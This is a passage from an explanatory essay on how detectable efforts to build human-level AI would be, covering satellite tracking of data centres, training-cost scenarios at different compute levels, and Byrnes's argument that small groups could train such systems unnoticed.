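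Outsiders could probably spot large data centres, which would reveal who could build human-level AI but probably not who was building it. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which surveyed public information, covered only 10 to 20%. But a satellite image can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a training run spread over a dozen sites would be even harder to recognise.

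If the required computation kept falling threefold a year and chips kept getting cheaper, the $46 billion run would cost about $13 million six years later, and many more companies and some universities could afford it.

If human-level AI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, nobody could build it for many years. An attempt in 7.9 years would need so many chips and power stations that it would show up in national economic statistics. A company that built it later, with better algorithms, could do so with a much smaller and less conspicuous project.

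An unknown algorithm that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP would be the hardest to detect. Training would take about 320 H100s three months and cost about $2 million at $3 per H100-hour. A startup or a university group could do that on rented chips, and outsiders would see no sign of it. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the first human-level AI may well come from such a group, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones. If the finished system also runs on a gaming PC, as he expects, he thinks only something like totalitarian surveillance could control its spread. About 130,000 of the gaming cards in his example had been sold when he wrote in January 2023.

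Some people argue that finding the algorithm sooner would be safer, because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes gives this little weight because he thinks enough hardware for many human-level AIs is already in private hands. He is probably right that waiting a few more years wouldn't affect whether a small group could build one, but it would affect how many copies could run soon afterwards, since running millions would still take large data centres.
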